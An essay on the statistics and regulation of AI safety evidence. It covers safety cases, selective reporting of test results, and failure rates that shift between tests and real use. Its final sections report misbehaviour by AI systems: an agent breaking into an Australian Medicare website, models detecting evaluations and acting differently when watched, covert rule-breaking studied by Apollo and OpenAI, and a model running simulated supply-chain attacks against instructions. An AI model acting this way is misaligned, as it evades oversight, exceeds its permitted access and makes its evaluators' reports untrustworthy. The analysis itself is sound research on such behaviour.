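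In a joint statement published by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), nuclear regulators hold that testing the finished product is not enough to assess software. Parkes (2022), in *Regulatory expectations for justification of COTS devices in the UK*, describes the two kinds of support that British practice now requires. The supplier has to demonstrate excellence at every stage of production, and independent assessors have to examine the software using different methods from its makers. EDF Energy (2012) took this approach for a newer reactor design, the UK EPR, and included statistical testing.

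### How doubt limits the claim

During the Sizewell B discussions, some people seem to have reasoned that because they were fairly confident of a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, they could safely treat 1 in 1,000 as the true rate. Bishop and colleagues worked out when this reasoning is sound.

Suppose an expert is confident, with probability 1 − x, that a system's failure probability is below y. To be safe, assume the worst that fits this belief:

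1. If the expert is right, the failure probability is as high as it can be, which is y. This has probability 1 − x.
2. If the expert is wrong, the system always fails. This has probability x.

The overall chance of failure on the next use is then

(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

The expert can use this figure as the failure probability in a wider safety calculation and know that it errs on the side of caution. For it to be 1 in 1,000 when y is 1 in 10,000, x must satisfy

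x = (0.001 − 0.0001)/(1 − 0.0001) = 0.00090.

To claim a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the expert therefore has to be 99.91 per cent confident that the system fails less than once in 10,000 uses. The formula treats the expert's doubt, x, and the failure bound, y, alike, so the final figure can never be smaller than x, however small y is.

Doubt about whoever reported the evidence is part of x. Suppose a regulator starts out thinking every failure rate equally likely, then watches about 4,600 clean tests. She can be 99 per cent sure that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, and the formula gives about 1 in 91. If she only read the developer's report, and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the developer would have issued a clean report whatever happened, x rises to about 2 per cent and the formula gives a worse figure, about 1 in 48.

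The first of these results is much too pessimistic, because a system that always fails could not have passed 4,600 tests in front of her. The assumption that the system always fails is harder to dismiss when she doubts the reporter, because if the report was invented, no tests ruled it out. She could reduce the effect of this doubt if she had grounds, independent of the report, for thinking that the model would fail at most once in 100 uses even if the report was invented. A 1 per cent doubt about the reporter would then add only 1 in 10,000 to the failure probability. Those grounds could come from a short test of her own or a limit on what the model can do.

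### Adding tests to what an expert already believes

Bishop and colleagues also show how to take account of clean tests without assuming that a system which has just passed them always fails. The method, called conservative Bayesian inference, asks the expert for only one prior belief, that the failure probability is below y with confidence 1 − x. It then looks for the most pessimistic set of beliefs that is consistent with this statement and updates it on the tests. That worst case puts probability 1 − x on a failure rate of exactly y and probability x on some higher rate z. After n tests without a failure, the chance of failure on the next use is

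[y(1 − y)^n(1 − x) + z(1 − z)^n x] / [(1 − y)^n(1 − x) + (1 − z)^n x],

where z is whatever value makes the result largest.

Suppose an expert is 99 per cent confident before testing that a system fails less than once in 2,000 uses. The cautious estimate of its failure rate is about 1 in 95. After 50 clean tests the estimate improves to about 1 in 1,745, because a system bad enough to matter would probably have failed by then. More tests bring the estimate closer to 1 in 2,000 but never below it, because the expert said nothing about lower rates.

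This calculation assumes that the tests took place, that they resembled real use and that the scorer caught every failure. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the clean report is baseless, the same method gives about 1 in 1,660 after 50 tests and about 1 in 1,070 after 3,000. The figure gets worse with more tests because, when the source is in doubt, a very long clean record makes the report look more suspicious.

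An expert who thinks the software might have no faults at all can eventually claim a failure rate below y, because each test without a failure makes it more likely that the software is faultless. A long enough run of such tests can support a claim of any failure rate above zero. It is reasonable to think that a simple, formally verified program might have no faults, but nobody could seriously believe this of a large language model.

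The usual worry about the method is that the expert's 99 per cent confidence may lack good evidence. Without that prior belief, 50 tests without a failure would support an upper bound on the failure rate of only about 1 in 17, so the final claim depends mostly on the belief. Littlewood and Strigini argue that strong prior beliefs need a scientific basis, and that software engineers have often made strong claims for their methods with little evidence. To conclude from only 1,000 hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours, one must more or less believe the figure already. Asking experts for a second belief about much lower rates would not be a good solution, because people are very poor at judging extreme probabilities, as Bishop and colleagues accept.

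In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collected figures on how often engineers "proved" a property of a program that turned out to be false. Until such figures exist, a developer's prior is mostly opinion. But a regulator who refuses to state a prior still has to decide whether the design evidence is good enough, and stating the prior as a number lets others challenge it. She can replace the developer's 99 per cent with her own figure and see how much of the claim still holds.

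### Building a safety case

A safety case sets out this reasoning as a hierarchy of claims. The top claim is that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Narrower claims below it together imply it, and the lowest claims rest on evidence. For the model that passed 3,000 tests, each of the five assumptions behind the bound would become a claim with its own evidence. The developer might support the claim about the tested version with a fingerprint, and the claim about the scorer with a check against human-graded answers. Evidence about the system's design would support other claims, such as that the model has no access to tools that could turn a bad answer into a bad action.

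*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a safety case of this kind for cyberattacks. The case's top claim is that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two claims support it: that the system would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks in any realistic setting, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. This is an inability argument, which is intended to show that the system couldn't cause the harm even without safeguards.

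Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. It requires the case's authors to search for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false or the evidence might not support it. The authors can also estimate the probability that each part holds and combine the estimates. For a fragment of the cyber case with just seven parts, Barrett and colleagues found that each part needed 99.3 per cent confidence for the whole to reach 95 per cent:

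0.993^7 = 0.952.

Adding the doubts gives nearly the same answer, because seven doubts of 0.7 per cent total 4.9 per cent. Barrett and colleagues expect such confidence to be very hard to achieve, especially where a claim depends on judgements about the future. A complete case would also have many more parts.

Even 95 per cent confidence in the case would be low for a serious harm, because the formula x + y − xy would then give a cautious failure probability of at least 1 in 20. Reducing the total doubt to the 0.0009 in the earlier example would require about 99.987 per cent confidence in each of the seven parts. Bloomfield and Rushby argued in 2025 that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones, and that everyday methods of assurance can't simply be scaled up to provide it.

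Barrett and colleagues suggest that separate arguments for the same claim might help. Two arguments that each left a 5 per cent doubt would together leave 0.25 per cent if they failed independently. But both might rely on the same assumption about what attackers can do. If that assumption were wrong, both arguments would fail, just as two programs can fail on the same hard input.

Evaluators have begun to examine AI companies' claims in a similar way. Apollo, for example, is to check OpenAI's claim that its models have not tried to subvert their developers. A test could show how often the models do this in invented situations, but the claim is about what happened inside the company. To check it, Apollo would need logs, evidence that the logs cover every relevant use, and reason to think that whoever searched them would recognise subversion. If the logs are incomplete, a search that finds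 nothing supports the claim only weakly, however many entries it covers.

Developers in aviation have a standard for how much of this work is enough. Barrett and colleagues point out that developers of the most advanced AI have no such standard and must decide for themselves.

### Looking for what one hopes to find

People who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they may look harder for evidence that it is safe than for evidence that it isn't. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, whose safety case was only a few years old, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. The people who prepared the Nimrod's had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and the work became a paperwork exercise that missed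 the main dangers.

Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that confirmation bias is a general weakness of safety cases. Someone who has to argue that a system is safe will tend to notice whatever supports that conclusion. She proposed that analysts instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

Supporters of safety cases can largely accept this. Assurance 2.0's search for defeaters is meant to serve the same purpose, and Barrett and colleagues recommend giving people outside the company the explicit job of finding flaws in the case. But the Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, which the review criticised for failing to do its job properly. An outside challenger therefore needs enough time and access to find problems, and the regulator should see which objections the developer answered and which it only recorded.

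The objection also applies to test counts, since a developer that wants a clean record can choose easy prompts or a lenient scorer. A safety case at least requires the developer to defend those choices in writing.

A more troubling objection for someone who receives a safety case is that its judgements are harder to check than a count. A regulator can rerun 3,000 tests and compare the number of failures. If the developer's experts are 99.3 per cent confident that they have considered every kind of attack, she has no similar way to check that figure. Barrett and colleagues accept that outsiders may struggle to trust probabilities that come from subjective judgement or undisclosed reasoning.

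One proposal is to have several language models play the part of a panel of experts. It is based on the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see one another's reasons and revise their answers. Anyone with the same models and instructions could repeat the exercise, so a regulator could see how the developer got its estimate. But a repeated estimate isn't necessarily accurate, since the same models would tend to repeat the same mistakes.

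A stronger reply is that a safety case separates what the regulator can check from what she has to accept. She can judge whether the narrower claims imply the main one by reading the argument, without trusting its author, which is the advantage Easwaran saw in a proof. To accept the evidence, she still needs testimony or her own inspection. A bare failure count depends on the same judgements about sampling and scoring but doesn't show them. It is easier to pass on partly because it leaves out what she would most need to question.

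### The failure rates that tests can support

The table shows how much failure-free testing a 95 per cent bound requires, assuming the tests resemble real use and the scorer misses no failures.

| Failure rate | Testing without a failure | Practical before release? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 requests | 3,000 requests | Yes |
| 1 in 100,000 requests | 300,000 requests | Yes, if scoring is cheap and reliable |
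| 1 in 100,000 hours | 100 machines for about four months | Yes, for products that are cheap to copy |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 10,000 machines for about four months | Rarely |
| 1 in a billion hours | 10,000 machines for about 34 years | No |

Littlewood and Strigini reject the idea that one numerical limit applies to every system, and note that cheaper computers have made much longer tests possible. As tests get longer, however, doubts about the test equipment and the scoring matter more than the number of tests. An AI developer could run three million prompts to support a failure rate of 1 in a million, but the claim could be badly wrong if even one real request in 10,000 were of a kind the tests left out.

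Tests before release can therefore support a bound of about 1 failure in 1,000 requests and, with very careful sampling and scoring, perhaps 1 in 100,000. The regulator can treat even 1 in 1,000 as settled only if she has very little doubt about the report or has other grounds for thinking the system can't be much worse. Tests before release can't establish a rate of one failure in a billion hours. If a use requires that rate, the regulator can refuse approval or, as at Sizewell B, require backups and restrictions that let the system fail more often without causing a catastrophe.

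## Whether the developer chose which results to report

A developer could truthfully report 3,000 clean tests after discarding an earlier 3,000 that went badly. People willing to rely on reports think a regulator can deter this by making it difficult or risky enough. Sceptics reply that a reader can never rule it out, because a report that leaves out runs can look exactly like a complete one. The sceptics are right about this, but whether the report is still useful depends on how far selection can distort a result and how easily a developer can do it.

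### One clean suite out of twenty

Suppose, to take an invented example, that a model fails on 1 per cent of prompts and its developer tests it in suites of 300 independent prompts. The model gets through a suite without failing with probability 0.99^300, or about 4.9 per cent. If the developer runs 20 suites, the chance that at least one is clean is

1 − (1 − 0.049)^20 = 0.63.

The developer then publishes the results of a suite with no failures and does not mention the others. Taken alone, that suite gives a 95 per cent upper confidence bound of just under 1 per cent on the failure rate. The full record would show about 60 failures in 6,000 tests.

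If the regulator knows there were 20 suites, she can correct for this by finding the failure rate at which the developer would have only a 5 per cent chance of getting at least one clean suite in 20 attempts. That rate is about 2 per cent, only double the bound for a single suite. Choosing from 1,000 suites would raise the bound to 3.2 per cent, and choosing from a million would raise it to 5.4 per cent. So a reliable limit on the number of attempts would be enough, and she doesn't have to prove that the developer hid nothing.

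This correction works only if the developer publishes whole suites. A developer could run 303 prompts, see three failures, and drop those three prompts as badly worded, leaving 300 passes from a single run. Even a model that fails half the time could get 300 passes this way from about 600 prompts. The regulator therefore needs the developer to finalize the prompts and the scoring rule before the run starts.

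### Choosing when to stop

Suppose a developer reports 2 failures in 1,000 tests. If it had planned to run exactly 1,000, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 160. If it had planned to stop at the second failure, the last test had to be a failure, so only the first 999 tests, with their one failure, are informative, and the bound is about 1 in 210. The bounds differ for the same prompts and replies because a frequentist confidence level describes how often a method would be wrong over many repetitions, and the two plans would produce different results if repeated.

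Many Bayesians think this is a mistake. Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage argued in 1963 that the rule for stopping an experiment is irrelevant to interpreting its data. Whichever plan the developer had in mind, a model with failure rate p produces this exact sequence of 1,000 results with probability p^2(1 − p)^998, so Bayes' theorem leads to the same conclusion about the model.

But the argument requires the developer to hand over all 1,000. A developer could keep testing until its last 300 tests are clean. A model with a 1 per cent failure rate will eventually pass 300 in a row, after about 1,940 tests on average. A Bayesian who sees the whole record doesn't need to correct for when the developer stopped, because the record includes the failures. If she sees only the last 300 tests, she will be as badly misled as a frequentist.

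Someone who did not run the tests can account for selective reporting by asking how likely the developer was to have a suite with no failures to show. A model that fails once in 1,000 uses passes a suite of 300 tests without a failure about 74 per cent of the time. If the developer ran only one suite, a clean result is about 15 times as likely from that model as from one that fails once in 100 uses. If the developer ran 20 suites and could choose which to report, having a clean result to show is only about 1.6 times as likely. Frequentists and Bayesians disagree about whether she needs to know the stopping rule, but on either view she needs to know about unreported runs.

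Frequentists also have a method that lets the developer stop testing whenever it likes. The regulator keeps a running score, known as an e-process, which starts at 1. The regulator multiplies the score by 0.999/0.99 after each clean test and divides it by 10 after each failure. If the true failure rate is 1 per cent or more, the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. A developer with no failures reaches 20 after 332 tests, so the freedom to stop requires few extra tests. Each failure adds about 254 clean tests to the number needed. The method still depends on a complete record, because a developer could defeat it by secretly restarting the score after each failure.

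### Making bad products unprofitable

Economists treat selective reporting as a game between a party with evidence and a party who has to act on it. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that hiding evidence can fail, because buyers who know that a seller has evidence will assume that whatever it holds back is bad. A seller with slightly better evidence then shows it to avoid being mistaken for the worst, and so on up the scale. A regulator who knew that a developer had run 20 test suites, and saw results from only one, could likewise assume that the other 19 contained failures. This inference fails if she doesn't know how many suites the developer ran, because an honest developer that ran only one has nothing more to show.

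Alfredo Di Tillio, Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen showed in 2021 that selection can even help a recipient who allows for it. Suppose a developer measures one model 20 times, with errors that follow a bell curve, and reports the best score. That score will be about 1.87 standard errors too high on average, but it will vary only about half as much as a single score would. A recipient who knows there were 20 measurements can subtract the excess and get a better estimate than a single score would give. A clean suite offers no such advantage, because failures can't go below zero, so a good model and a mediocre one may both show zero.

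Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, ask instead what would stop a company from submitting a product it knows to be bad. Let C be the cost of a trial, R the profit from approval, and α the probability that a bad product is approved. The company expects to make αR − C, so it has no financial reason to try if

αR ≤ C, or α ≤ C/R.

In their example, a drug trial costs $10 million, and an ineffective drug has a 5 per cent chance of being approved. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug expects to lose $5 million by running the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it expects to gain $40 million. Suppose there are 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, and effective drugs have an 80 per cent chance of approval. If every company runs the trial, about 56 per cent of approved drugs will be ineffective. Cutting the false-approval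 rate to 0.5 per cent would make testing an ineffective drug unprofitable on average, even when approval is worth $1 billion.

Bates and colleagues applied this reasoning to three simplified versions of the FDA's approval standards, assuming trials cost $50 million in total. The table shows what a company could expect to make by submitting a placebo.

| Standard | Chance of approval | Approval worth $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
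|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in two trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
| Success in one trial, with a stricter threshold | 0.5% | −$45 million | about zero | +$450 million |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

The rule also deters repeated attempts. If each attempt costs C and brings in at most C on average, 20 attempts are no more profitable than one. But this holds only if the developer has to pay for every attempt, and AI developers can run private tests for almost nothing.

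A very profitable AI model would therefore need a much stricter test than the usual 5 per cent. Suppose each test costs a dollar and releasing the model would bring $10 billion in profit. To make it unprofitable to submit a model that fails once in 1,000 requests, the regulator would have to require about 13,500 tests in a row without a failure. Such a model would pass about once in 740,000 attempts. A developer could afford 13,500 tests, but a model that fails a tenth as often would pass only 26 per cent of the time. If the regulator charged $100 million for each attempt, she could accept a 1 per cent chance of approving the worse model and require only about 4,600 tests. The better model would then pass 63 per cent of the time. She would have to scale the fee to expected profit, or small developers could never apply.

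Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, extend the approach to companies that can stop testing at any time. They prove that when the reward comes at the end, no stopping rule can make a bad product profitable on average if the reward divided by the entry cost is an e-process, and that some stopping rule can if it is not. A regulator could also grant market access in stages. For an entry cost of $10 million, the regulator might allow sales worth $50 million in profit when the score reaches 10 and another $100 million when it reaches 20. A bad product has at most a 1 in 10 chance of reaching the first stage and a 1 in 20 chance of reaching the second, so it would earn at most $10 million on average.

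These rules deter only a company that knows its product is bad. A developer that overestimates its model will still apply, so the regulator has to rely on the test to catch the problem.

### What drug companies left out

In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and his colleagues compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the journal articles on those trials. A company that wants the FDA to approve a drug has to give the agency the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, so the files include unpublished ones. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA considered positive had appeared in journals. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 had not appeared, and 11 of the other 14 gave the impression of a positive result. As a result, 94 per cent of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA considered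 only 51 per cent of all the trials positive. The drugs' apparent effect was 32 per cent larger in the journals than in the FDA's data.

The FDA had the missing trials, so this selection misled doctors and patients rather than the regulator. A regulator of AI who sees only the results a developer chooses to send her can be misled as the doctors were.

Reporting later improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals reported 47 per cent of the negative trials in a way that agreed with the FDA, up from 11 per cent for the older drugs. They exaggerated the newer drugs' effect by 0.05 on a standard scale, down from 0.10 for the older drugs.

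Their list of the newer trials suggests that public registration made trials harder to hide. All 22 trials with a registry number were published, but six of the eight without one were not. Registration did not guarantee accurate reporting, though. For two of the registered trials, both of the drug desvenlafaxine, the FDA found the results not significant, but the journal article reported them as significant. The numbers are small, and registration was more common among the later trials, so other changes in practice may explain part of the difference in publication.

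Registers can also stop researchers from choosing their main outcome after seeing the data. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only two did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

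That perfect overlap makes it hard to separate the effect of registration from everything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin found that the share of trials using a placebo had hardly changed, so tougher comparisons don't explain the decline. Publication bias is also unlikely to explain it, because nearly all trials of this size are published. A shortage of promising new heart drugs remains a serious alternative. The best evidence that registration caused the decline is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, the reported success rate might have been close to what it was before 2000. An AI developer has the same freedom if it can choose among several scoring rules after seeing the answers.

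### Private versions on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website where people enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that companies could enter several private versions of a model without having to publish all the scores. Between January and March 2025 they counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. The researchers couldn't see the private scores, so they didn't show that either company released its highest-scoring version.

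To find out how much a company could gain by choosing which score to report, researchers entered two identical copies of a small model in a leaderboard. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which made these models and competes with the companies they criticised.

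LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference in their scores is just noise. That is right, but a company that can publish the higher of two such scores benefits from the noise. If the margins of about 21 points are 95 per cent intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average. LMArena estimates the excess at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

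LMArena also says that a much larger gain in the paper, of about 100 points, came from a simulation with an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. That figure does look unreliable, because *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives the simulated gain as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty versions in another.

LMArena's operators had earlier replied that companies couldn't simply report their highest score, because the site published only the score of the model they released. The blogger Simon Willison was disappointed that they ignored the main problem, that a company can test dozens of versions and keep only the best score. LMArena's better defence is that people keep voting after a model's release, so luck affects the score less as new votes arrive. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the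 score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived. A safety report normally gets no such new evidence, but a regulator could get the same benefit by ordering a new test of whichever version the developer chose.

Singh and colleagues want the site to permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many of these each company can test at a time. With every score published, readers could count a company's attempts, which they need to do to correct for selection.

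Selective reporting of AI safety results is much harder to measure, because there is no public equivalent of the FDA's files to compare them with. Brundage and colleagues say that public information rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings. Outside assessments don't fully solve this, since developers can influence their timing and scope, and whether anyone publishes them. The leaderboard shows that companies will test many versions in private when the rules allow it, but not how often they hide safety failures.

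### The Medicare breach

Some of the most important safety evidence comes from incidents that planned tests were not designed to find. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved data that were not public. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

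Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents released to parliament. The breach took place on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, at least 29 days later, the company emailed an address that the agency responsible for Medicare keeps for security tips from the public. Agency staff noticed the email the next day. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent, so the government was responsible for part of the delay.

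Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

The company looked for the breach itself and eventually reported it, so this is not a clear case of concealment. But for at least 29 days, it knew something important about its agent that Australia's government did not.

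A legal deadline would leave less to the developer's judgement. Fortune (2026) reports that the EU's AI Act gives developers of the riskiest general-purpose models two days to report the most severe incidents and 15 days to report other serious ones, and that no American law requires OpenAI to disclose such incidents. A 15-day limit starting on 12 August would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before the email. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

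### Registers, logs and penalties

An AI test register could work much like one for drug trials. Before a run, the developer would enter the model version, the source of the prompts, the scoring rule, the number of tests or the stopping rule, and the main result it will report. Every entry would need a result, including entries for runs the developer abandoned. A laboratory's master schedule under Good Laboratory Practice already does some of this for chemical studies. Cryptographic commitments could stop a developer from altering its entries later.

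The developer could still run unregistered tests. Twenty suites of 300 prompts use so little computing power that nobody would notice them in the company's accounts. The regulator can make unregistered tests useless as evidence by counting only registered tests with fresh prompts. But the developer may learn from an unregistered test that its model fails in a way the registered test doesn't cover. To learn about such a failure, the regulator would need complete logs, a requirement that the developer report serious failures, and protection for employees who report omissions.

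Complete logs would also show how often developers report selectively. A public body could collect every safety result from several developers for a year and compare them with what the companies published, as Turner's team did with antidepressant trials. If the results mostly matched, regulators would have good reason to rely on developers' reports. If the companies had left out failures, regulators would know how large a correction to make.

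Penalties would work much better with good logs, which make hidden results easier to discover. Suppose approval is worth $1 billion to a developer that can get it only by hiding a failed suite. To deter the developer, the penalty multiplied by the chance of discovery has to exceed $1 billion. If that chance is 1 in 10, the penalty must be more than $10 billion, which few governments would impose and few companies could pay. If it is 9 in 10, about $1.1 billion would be enough.

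## Whether a failure rate measured in tests holds in use

Even if a developer registers every run, keeps complete logs and publishes every failure, the system can fail much more often in use than the reported rate suggests. The developer measured that rate on test inputs under test conditions. Users may send different inputs, under different conditions, to a product that differs from the one the developer tested.

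### The same system with different inputs

Suppose a system fails on 0.1 per cent of ordinary inputs and on 5 per cent of unusual ones, such as requests in a language that few of its users speak. If unusual inputs make up 1 per cent of the tests, the failure rate in the tests is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5% = 0.149%.

If they make up 10 per cent of real use, the failure rate in use is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%.

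The system therefore fails about four times as often in use as in the tests, although it hasn't changed and the developer counted correctly. At a million requests a day, that means 5,900 failures instead of about 1,500.

An upper confidence bound doesn't allow for this difference. A developer that ran 3,000 tests would expect four or five failures. Four failures give a 95 per cent bound of about 0.3 per cent, roughly half the true rate in use. With 300,000 tests the bound would typically fall to about 0.16 per cent, because further testing only makes the estimate of the failure rate in tests more precise.

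The developer can correct part of the error by reporting each kind of input separately. The regulator can then weight the two failure rates by her own estimate of the mix in use. But 3,000 tests would include only about 30 unusual inputs, and the system would handle all 30 without a failure about 21 per cent of the time. Even with no failures in those 30, the upper bound on its failure rate for unusual inputs would be 9.5 per cent. The developer should therefore make unusual inputs a much larger share of its tests than they are of use, and correct for this when it calculates the overall rate.

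This works only for kinds of input that somebody has thought of. It also requires an estimate of how often each kind occurs in use, which is hard to make for a product nobody has used yet.

### A sepsis alarm in other hospitals

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that can damage the organs. Epic, a large American supplier of medical records software, sells hospitals a model that scores each patient's risk of developing sepsis. For the first version, Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't, so random scores would give an AUC of 0.5.

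In 2021 Andrew Wong and his colleagues compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At their alert threshold, the model missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis, although it would have raised an alert in 18 per cent of all stays. Only 12 per cent of those alerts would have been for patients with sepsis.

Other hospitals got very different results. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside evaluations of the first version found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range. Differences in method may explain some of the variation, since researchers can judge the model by each patient's highest score or by every score it gives. But a hospital that had only Epic's figures could not have known where between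 0.47 and 0.83 its own result would fall.

A difference in patients can matter even if the model treats each kind of patient identically everywhere. In Michigan, about 6.6 per cent of stays involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in 33 per cent of those and, wrongly, in 17 per cent of the rest, so the share of alerts that were correct was

(0.33 × 0.066)/(0.33 × 0.066 + 0.17 × 0.934) = 12%.

In a hospital where only 2 per cent of stays involved sepsis, the same calculation implies that less than 4 per cent of alarms would be correct. Nurses there would answer about 25 false alarms for every correct one, compared with about seven in Michigan.

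Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays across four American health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. These scores are much better, but performance still varied considerably between institutions, and the model raised many false alarms. The researchers advise each hospital to check the model on its own patients. A review, *Transforming sepsis management*, describes the same difficulty in medical AI more widely and attributes it to differences in patients, medical practice and record quality.

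### Systems that detect a test

The Michigan patients differed from Epic's, but the model could not detect that it was being evaluated. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that could detect an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, since nobody steers a car running on laboratory rollers. During a test, the car ran its full emissions controls. On the road, it released up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

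Any laboratory that repeated the official test would have got the same good result. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University instead put portable instruments into cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens exceeded the limit by 5 to 35 times. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, when the software was in about 11 million cars.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model might come to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. Researchers have shown that models can often recognize tests. In 2025 Joe Needham and his colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked models which were which. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved an AUC of 0.83, and the human comparison group achieved 0.92.

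A model's ability to detect a test matters only if it changes what the model does. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that they had trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from a user. After the training, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent across 26 evaluations. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered the reasoning to increase or reduce this awareness, greater awareness lowered the rate of covert actions. They couldn't rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement.

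OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports more recent measurements by Apollo. At one high reasoning-effort setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's figure rose to 50.6 per cent. Apollo had only three days to test the model, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

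A simple calculation shows how large the resulting error could be. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it detects a test, and that it detects a share w of the tests. If the tests are otherwise alike, then

measured rate = (1 − w) × rate when it detects nothing.

If w is 50.6 per cent, the rate in use is about twice the measured rate, which a regulator could allow for. But a model may also detect a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, so w could be higher. If w is 99 per cent, the rate in use is 100 times the measured rate. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did, so written reasoning may also become a worse guide to w. Good behaviour in the tests can't show that the model failed to detect them, which is a practical case of the transmission failure discussed earlier.

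OpenAI tried to make its tests more like real use by replaying tasks its employees had given Codex, its coding agent. For each of 54,218 tasks, it kept the earlier conversation and had the new model write the last turn, while another model simulated the tools. A monitoring program then looked for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without permission. It flagged 34 for Astra (0.063 per cent) and 73 for Sol (0.135 per cent).

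The simulation was realistic but not perfect. A judge model asked to pick the original from a pair of transcripts chose Astra's simulated one 42.6 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 9.6 per cent of the simulated tasks and Sol's in 2.8 per cent, compared with 0.76 per cent for the various models that did the original work. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either Astra or Sol mentioned being evaluated, Astra still had 57 per cent fewer serious flags. Awareness of being evaluated is therefore less likely to explain the improvement, though the models may have been aware without mentioning it in their reasoning. OpenAI also warns against treating the result as a direct measure of safety among outside customers, whose tasks differ from its employees'.

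### Testing a different configuration

Evaluators often switch off a product's safeguards to learn what the underlying model would do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with Astra by disabling its cyber classifiers, separate programs meant to block attacks. AISI gave the model difficult security puzzles in a simulation in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the tools and websites, so no real system was at risk.

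Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Such an attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install. Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval.

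Changing the wording of the instructions cut the rate thirtyfold. In the system card's account of AISI's evaluation, Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when its instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

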